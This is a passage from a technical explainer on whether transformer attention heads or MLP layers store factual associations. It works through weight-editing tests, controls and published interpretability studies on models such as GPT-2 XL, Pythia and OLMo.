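because e eᵀ = |e|² and uᵀ u = |u|². The entry is now exactly zero. To delete an entry from a table built with the first MLP, one uses that table's vector for "iPod" in place of e.

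Editing a single mapping can have a much smaller effect than removing the whole head, as the toy head shows. For Walkman and Sony, the edit changes only the 0.5 in the second row of W_VO, setting it to zero. The enriched Walkman vector is (0, 1, 0, 2), so Sony's score falls from 6.5 to 6.0. Removing the whole head would reduce the score to zero, so someone who ran only that ablation might attribute all 6.5 to the mapping, which contributes 0.5.

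Before running the edit on GPT-2 XL, one can predict its direct effect. Apart from the normalising scales, the edit should lower the logit of "Apple" through position s by

A_Ns × (x_s · e / |e|²) × M(iPod, Apple)

The middle factor measures how much of the original embedding direction remains in the vector, and it may be small. If the later layers of GPT-2 XL barely use the raw embedding, as McDougall and colleagues found for the smallest GPT-2, deleting the raw entry will have very little effect, and the version with the first MLP is the fairer test.

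Other entries will change too, unless the token vectors are perpendicular:

M′(s′, t′) = M(s′, t′) − M(s, t) × (e_s′ · e_s / |e_s|²) × (u_t′ · u_t / |u_t|²)

Here s and t are iPod and Apple, and s′ and t′ are any other pair of tokens. If the deleted entry is 2 and another product's embedding has an overlap of 0.6 with iPod's (the first factor in brackets), that product's entry for "Apple" falls by 1.2. This side effect could be a serious problem, since similar products tend to have similar embeddings.

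A better choice of direction reduces it. One replaces eᵀ/|e|² in the edit with the column

k = C⁻¹ eᵀ / (e C⁻¹ eᵀ)

where C is the average of xᵀx over vectors that the head reads in a sample of text. The entry still becomes zero because e k = 1. Among all columns with this property, k gives the smallest average squared change in what the head writes on the sample.

The edited matrix can have a rank of 65, one more than the head's W_V and W_O can produce, so it is easier to leave the stored weights unchanged and subtract the extra term from the head's output while the model runs.

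The test needs controls. One is to delete an unrelated entry of similar size, such as the one for "iPod" and "Perse", which should barely affect the answer. Another is to ask about other products and check that their makers' scores stay the same. Adding an entry in place of the deleted one tests the opposite direction. The term c eᵀ vᵀ / (|e|² |v|²), where v is the unembedding of "Sony", adds c to the entry for "iPod" and "Sony". If the model uses this part of the head, the score for "Sony" should rise relative to "Apple" by roughly the predicted amount.

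The strongest evidence that the model uses the mapping would be a drop close to the predicted size for the iPod and almost no drop for the controls. If ablating the head lowers the logit for "Apple" but deleting the entry doesn't, the answer depends on the head but not on the mapping. If neither has any effect, self-repair may be the reason, so both tests need repeating with the later components held fixed. The edit may also work as predicted but be too small to change the top answer, so the test should measure the difference between logits.

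### What each test rules out

| Test | What a positive result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs and other heads | The head promotes typical answers for any subject | Whether the entry plays any role in a real query |
| Attention from the last position | The head ignores the subject on this query | What the head writes, and whether it raises or lowers the answer |
| Direct contribution by position | The head's support comes from other words, or favours rivals equally | Whether the association comes from the head or from earlier layers |
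| Splitting the subject's vector | Later additions supply all of the score | Whether the model needs the contribution |
| Ablating the head | The answer is independent of the head | Which of its mappings matter; a null result may reflect self-repair |
| Blocking one attention weight | The head matters only through other positions | Which part of the subject's vector matters |
| Patching in another subject's vector | The head writes the same thing for any subject | Whether it responds to the embedding, unless one swaps only that |
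| Deleting one entry | The answer is independent of the mapping | Whether other heads hold the same mapping, and whether the result extends to other queries |

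## Does a mapping in a head mean that the fact is stored there?

Suppose that deleting the entry for "iPod" and "Apple" did cost the model its answer. It would still be unclear whether the head contains the fact or only helps to pass it on. Geva and colleagues found matching entries for about a third of extraction events and took them as evidence that heads encode factual associations in their parameters. There are three ways to explain why a head writes "Apple":

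- The head stores the pair. Its input only needs to identify the iPod, and its weights supply the company.
- Earlier MLPs look up the company and add it to the subject's vector. The head reads it there and passes it on.
- Both happen, and the model adds up the results.

The toy head does both for the enriched Walkman, and most of Sony's score comes from copying. Below, a component stores an association if its input identifies the subject but doesn't reveal the attribute, and its output reveals the attribute.

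### What heads write when they read an enriched subject

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The prompts cover ten relations, including athletes' sports, countries' capitals and the makers of products. The researchers kept only prompts where the correct attribute was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it usually ranked first.

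For each prompt, they listed other attributes of the subject ("Rome" for the Colosseum) and other possible answers to the question ("Spain"). They then used direct logit attribution, separately for each attended position, to find out which of these words each head promotes and whether the contribution comes from the subject or from the words expressing the relation. This gave three types of head:

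- Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their contribution to the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They promote attributes of the subject.
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads fall in between. They add attributes of the subject to a range of possible answers.

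The MLPs at the last position also promote many possible answers. For the Eiffel Tower's country, their top tokens include fragments of "Burkina Faso" and "Estonia", and they don't favour France. Subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and these MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower the logit. The 30% covers only MLPs at the last position, whereas enrichment takes place at the subject, so it isn't evidence that MLPs store the facts.

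Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the model recalls facts by addition. Several components raise the right answer's score for different reasons, and their sum is more reliable than any one of them. In an example with invented numbers, a subject head for Michael Jordan might add 2 to the scores of both "basketball" and "USA", while a relation head adds 2 to those of "USA" and "France". "USA" then has the highest total, 4, although each head adds just as much to another answer.

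To test how much each group of heads matters, they removed its direct contributions to the logits. The effect on prediction loss varied a lot between relations. When the model predicted a product's maker, the loss rose by 112% without the subject heads and by 578% without the relation heads. When it predicted an athlete's sport, the loss rose by only 17% without the subject heads and by 346% without the mixed heads.

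They also multiplied enriched subject vectors by the heads' value-output matrices and the unembedding. This is the reading that uses the subject's actual vector in place of its embedding. The results for three subject heads, showing only tokens with a probability above 1%, include:

| Subject | Head 9, layer 21 | Head 2, layer 17 | Head 17, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball, shooting | USA, America, Chicago | Jordan, Nile |
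| David Beckham | soccer, football | London, UK, England | – |
| Roger Federer | tennis | Switzerland, Swiss | – |
| Stephen Hawking | – | England, Britain | – |
| The Colosseum | fight | Italy, Rome | Italy, Rome |

Head 9 in layer 21 gives the right sport for each of the three athletes and nothing for Stephen Hawking, but its topic is broader than athletes and their sports. Across 10,000 other factual prompts, its top tokens also included words for alcohol, guns and the stock market. It gives "energy" for the physicist Niels Bohr and "fight" for the Colosseum.

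These outputs fit a head that reads a few broad properties of whatever subject it attends to. They don't rule out that the head stores particular pairs, because by this stage the vector contains both the subject's name and what earlier layers have added. The name can still affect the output. For example, head 17 in layer 17 produces the country Jordan and the Nile from Michael Jordan's vector, presumably because of his surname.

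### Heads that answer a different question

A subject head promotes the same attributes whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some heads still raise the score of "basketball" considerably, which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. This happens because the relation can change only how much the head attends to the subject.

Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases, all about countries, in which a head attends less to the subject when the relation makes the head's attributes irrelevant. One is head 2 in layer 17, which attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. By contrast, head 17 in layer 22, which extracts basketball, attends strongly to Michael Jordan across prompts about different relations.

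Even a head that stores the pair "iPod" and "Apple" wouldn't contain the whole fact that Apple makes the iPod, because the pair doesn't include the relation between them.

A head can also write the right attribute without attending to the subject. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a relation head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the words of the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped those words from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport, so the sport must have reached the relation's position before the head read from it.

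All three types of head also appear in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the detailed results come from one model and few prompts. Chughtai and colleagues say the boundaries between the types are somewhat arbitrary. They also tried to avoid attributes that a name reveals by itself, such as the gender of someone called Michael. A head is most likely to work directly from the embedding in such cases, so the study may understate how often heads do this.

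### Where does an athlete's sport come from?

Finding where an attribute first appears requires tracing it back through the layers. In the series *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in Pythia-2.8B for the sports of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. They chose athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

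The most important head was head 20 in layer 16. It contributes to the answer directly. It also attends to its own position at the end of the athlete's name and writes the sport there for later heads to read. A large part of what the next five most important heads contribute comes from this output. One of them is head 9 in layer 21, the apparent table of athletes and sports, so at least some of the information it appears to store comes from the earlier head.

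Head 20 in layer 16 in turn depends mainly on MLP outputs at the end of the name. To test whether it only reads the result, the team discarded everything the model does from layer 16 onwards and used a linear classifier instead:

scores = (x − x̄) W_VO U_sports

Here x is the vector at the last token of the name, x̄ is the average of such vectors, W_VO belongs to head 20 in layer 16, and U_sports contains the three columns of U for the sports. The classifier was right for 98% of the athletes. The full model was right for 100%, but the way the athletes were selected guaranteed that. Later components can make the model more confident, but this one matrix is nearly enough to choose among the three sports.

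The same classifier was already about 90% accurate on vectors from layer 6. It worked almost as well when the text contained only the athlete's name, so the model looks up the sport even when the prompt doesn't require it. Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages reduced accuracy only slightly, while disabling attention in either of the first two layers reduced it severely. This suggests that the first two layers combine the parts of the name and that MLPs then look up the sport. With both the preceding text and the later attention outputs removed, accuracy was 85% at layer 6 and up to 94% with more MLP layers.

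The evidence is strong for this task, but choosing among three sports is easier than picking one company out of thousands. The team also notes that a surname's embedding often contains some information about the sport before the lookup begins.

### Why a linear head can't do this lookup

The heads' linearity gives a more general reason to expect the lookup in the MLPs. For athletes with a two-token name, the Google DeepMind team could replace the input to the lookup with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and still get 86% accuracy on a filtered set. With such a sum, any linear score must satisfy

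f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If both real players score 10 for basketball, the two invented names score 10 on average, so at least one of them scores 10 or more. A value-output matrix therefore can't give all the real players a high score without also giving one to some invented names. An MLP can, because its non-linear function can respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together without responding to either one alone.

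A head's attention weights are not linear, so a head could in principle attend to the right combinations and ignore the others. Head 17 in layer 22 does attend more to basketball players than to athletes in other sports. But the token table leaves attention out, so it would not show a fact encoded this way.

One MLP neuron in layer 5 shows part of how the lookup works. It responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its output with the average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and part of its effect reaches the answer through head 20 in layer 16. But the neuron partly amplifies baseball information that is already present, and it sometimes responds to unrelated text.

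No single neuron seems to retrieve everything about a person either. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly unrelated to the ones that mattered for another. The team says it mostly failed to explain how the MLPs perform the lookup. So we have good evidence that the MLPs supply these facts, but no readable list of facts in their weights to compare with a head's token table.

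### How far does the linear readout extend?

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how many relations a model resolves in an approximately linear way once it has enriched the subject. For each relation, they looked for a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

o ≈ β s W + b

where s is the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, o is the final vector at the last position and β is a scaling constant. They computed W from derivatives of the model's own output, averaged over eight examples, so it summarises everything between s and o, not one head. The main test was whether the map gave the same top token as the full model for other subjects.

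The tests covered 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of these relations, the map's answer matched the model's for more than half of the subjects. Maps applied to the raw embeddings did much worse, so the method depends on enrichment. The maps also work in reverse. Shifting the subject's vector in the direction that a map associates with another answer often made the model give that answer, which suggests that the model uses these directions.

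For companies and their chief executives, no linear method matched the model's answer more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies in the dataset. Hernandez and colleagues report that their method fails most often when the answers are names of people or companies. The set of possible names may be too large for the model to encode linearly in a single layer. The iPod-Apple pair is in this group, so the results for athletes may not apply to it.

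The subject's vector can contain an attribute that the model doesn't give as its answer. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeat a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then ask for the fact. GPT-J gave the true answer for only 2% of them. The linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first for 54%.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, provide further evidence that the readout depends on the subject's vector. In OLMo-3-7B, a linear map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals, but only 7.5% for people's fathers. To explain the difference, they built a second readout from the prompt "{} is known for", which doesn't mention any relation. The higher this readout ranked the model's answers for a relation, the more accurate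 that relation's linear map tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. The correlation was positive in all seven models tested, though only 0.43 in GPT-J.

In another experiment, they split each linear map into a constant part and a part that depends on the subject. The map for capitals gave the right city for 12 of 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. It also gave the right capital for 12 when they replaced its subject part with the one from the map for largest cities. The constant part alone gave none. The subject part therefore seems to supply information about the country that is useful for both questions, and the constant part to steer the result toward one of them. This resembles the different roles of subject heads and relation heads.

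These studies examine what a subject's vector makes available, and a correlation across relations doesn't prove that the model computes its answer in the same way. Rohweder and colleagues also found that Geva and colleagues' attributes rate was a poor predictor, with a correlation of −0.40 in OLMo-3-7B. A vector can contain many words related to a subject without making a particular attribute easy to read.

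### How a readout can look like a stored pair

A head that only reads out attributes can still map "iPod" to "Apple" in its token table, because token embeddings already contain some associations. Suppose a copying version of the toy head has only the two 3s in its matrix, and the embedding of iPod gains a small component in Apple's direction, making it (1, 0, 0.1, 0). The table entry for iPod and Apple is then 0.3 and the entry for iPod and Sony is 0, so "Apple" ranks above "Sony" in the iPod row even though the head only copies.

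As before, the head adds much more to "Apple" once earlier layers have strengthened that component. The table identifies the right pair and the right head, but the link between the two words comes from the embedding and the earlier layers. Counting matches in the top ten makes this problem worse because even a very small entry can rank highly.

Some published rows might come from heads that roughly preserve their input and promote similar words. For example, the iPod row of head (37, 3) in GPT-2 XL has "iPod" itself in second place, next to "Macintosh" and "MacBook". A head that stores associations with Apple would also produce such a row, so we can't tell from the row alone which kind of head it is.

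The random matrices that Elhelo and Geva used as a control don't settle whether the fact is stored in the head, because a random matrix scrambles the similarities that a copying head preserves. A better control, which Gould and colleagues used for successor heads, is to decode the head's input without applying the head. If "Apple" is already near the top of the decoded tokens, the head may only be preserving an existing similarity.

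### The case for storage in heads

None of this means that heads are unable to store facts. A matrix can store a list of pairs as a sum:

W = Σ_j e_jᵀ v_j

where e_j is the embedding of subject j, scaled to length 1, and v_j is a row vector pointing toward the attribute's unembedding. Reading subject k then gives

e_k W = v_k + Σ_{j≠k} (e_k · e_j) v_j

The first term is the right attribute. The second is interference from subjects with similar embeddings, and it disappears if the embeddings are perpendicular. Researchers call such a matrix an associative memory. A head in GPT-2 XL is 64 dimensions wide, so it can store all 43 country-capital pairs from Elhelo and Geva's test exactly, as long as no country's embedding is a weighted sum of the others.

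According to Rohweder and colleagues, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025) apply this idea to the weights of attention heads and MLPs alike. They prove that the capacity of a transformer with a single layer, measured in facts, grows in proportion to its parameter count. They also prove that such a model can store more of the facts in attention and fewer in the MLP, or the reverse. In GPT-2 XL, each MLP has about 20 million weights, and the value and output matrices of the 25 attention heads in the same layer have about 5 million. If capacity were proportional to these counts, the heads could hold a fifth of the facts.

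The theorem shows what is possible, which may not be what training produces in a deep model. In a one-layer transformer, attention comes before the only MLP, so there are no enriched vectors for a head to read. Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied another one-layer setting, in which the subject embeddings contain a sum of attributes and a small MLP selects among them. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the two accounts may be compatible in a large model. One would describe how early layers enrich a subject, and the other how the model then selects an attribute.

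The answer may also depend on the type of model, given the evidence that Qwen-type models rely more on attention than GPT-type models do.

### Do the same heads keep the same facts during training?

If heads stored facts stably, we might expect the same heads to stay involved in a particular answer as training continues. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B across 40 stages of training and in the finished model. At each stage, they traced back from the output to find the components that contributed to about 160 facts. They sorted these components by how widely they contribute, from general ones to those that matter only for a specific answer.

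The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423, or from 11% to 41% of all heads. Heads specific to one answer increased from 11 to 99 and changed the most. Only 20% of the heads that were answer-specific in either the last intermediate stage or the finished model were answer-specific in both. The MLPs looked more stable.

The model could answer most of these questions long before the heads settled, which is some evidence for storage in the MLPs, but this evidence is limited in two ways. First, the last intermediate stage came after 838 billion tokens of training text and the finished model after about 2.7 trillion, so more than two-thirds of training lies between them. Second, a head leaves the answer-specific group if it becomes useful for other facts, even if it keeps the original association.

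The comparison with MLPs is also uneven. Hakimi and colleagues point out that they used a much higher threshold for MLPs and treated each MLP layer, which contains thousands of neurons, as one unit. They note that both choices may make MLPs look more general than they are. The study shows that the set of heads involved in an answer changes during training, but it doesn't show what any head's weights contain.

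### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Changing the weights and seeing where a change alters the answer may not settle the dispute. Chughtai and colleagues cite a warning from Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that how well an edit works in a layer may be an unreliable guide to where the fact is stored.

The toy model shows why. Suppose an MLP adds Apple's direction to the iPod's vector, giving (1, 0, 2, 0), and the copying head copies this, adding 6 to "Apple". Changing the head's first row to (0, 0, 0, 10) makes it also add 10 to "Sony". The model now answers "Sony", so the edit has succeeded, but only because the head's new association outweighs the link between the iPod and Apple, which is still in the MLP.

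Conversely, removing an association from one component may leave the answer unchanged if other components hold it too. Of the weight edits proposed for head (37, 3), adding an entry for "iPod" and "Sony" shows that the head can influence the answer, but it would work equally well if the head had never stored the maker. Deleting the original entry is more informative, but the entry may still reflect a similarity in the embeddings.

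### What each account predicts for an ambiguous name

The accounts differ most clearly when no single token of the subject reveals the attribute. "Tim" and "Duncan" are ordinary names, but together they identify a basketball player. Early attention layers can combine information from the two tokens in any of the accounts.

| Test on "Tim Duncan" | The head stores the pair | MLPs look it up | Both contribute |
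|---|---|---|---|
| Look for "basketball" in the "Duncan" row | High score | No particular score | Somewhat raised |
| Remove the early MLPs' outputs at "Duncan" | The head still writes "basketball" | The head stops writing it | The head writes it less strongly |
| Ask about an invented "Michael Duncan" | Often "basketball" | No special preference | A weak push toward "basketball" |
| Delete the entry for "Duncan" and "basketball" | The answer loses most of its support | Almost no change | The answer loses some support |

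For the second test, the early MLPs should start after the first layer, because Pythia's first MLP works partly as a second set of embeddings.

The results for athletes mostly match the second column of predictions, in which MLPs do the lookup. Surnames sometimes contain information about sport, so heads may also make a smaller direct contribution. Names can also lead a model to the wrong person. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B associated the actor Barry Sobel with "Jewish" and "Israel", probably because of the rabbi Henry Sobel.

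It is harder to tell where a fact is stored when the subject is a single token, such as "Egypt". The token's embedding already identifies the country, so a head could store the capital without combining several tokens. *Fact Finding* covers only athletes, and Chughtai and colleagues applied the heads' matrices to enriched vectors, which may already contain the capital. It therefore remains plausible that heads store facts about countries, and perhaps about "iPod".
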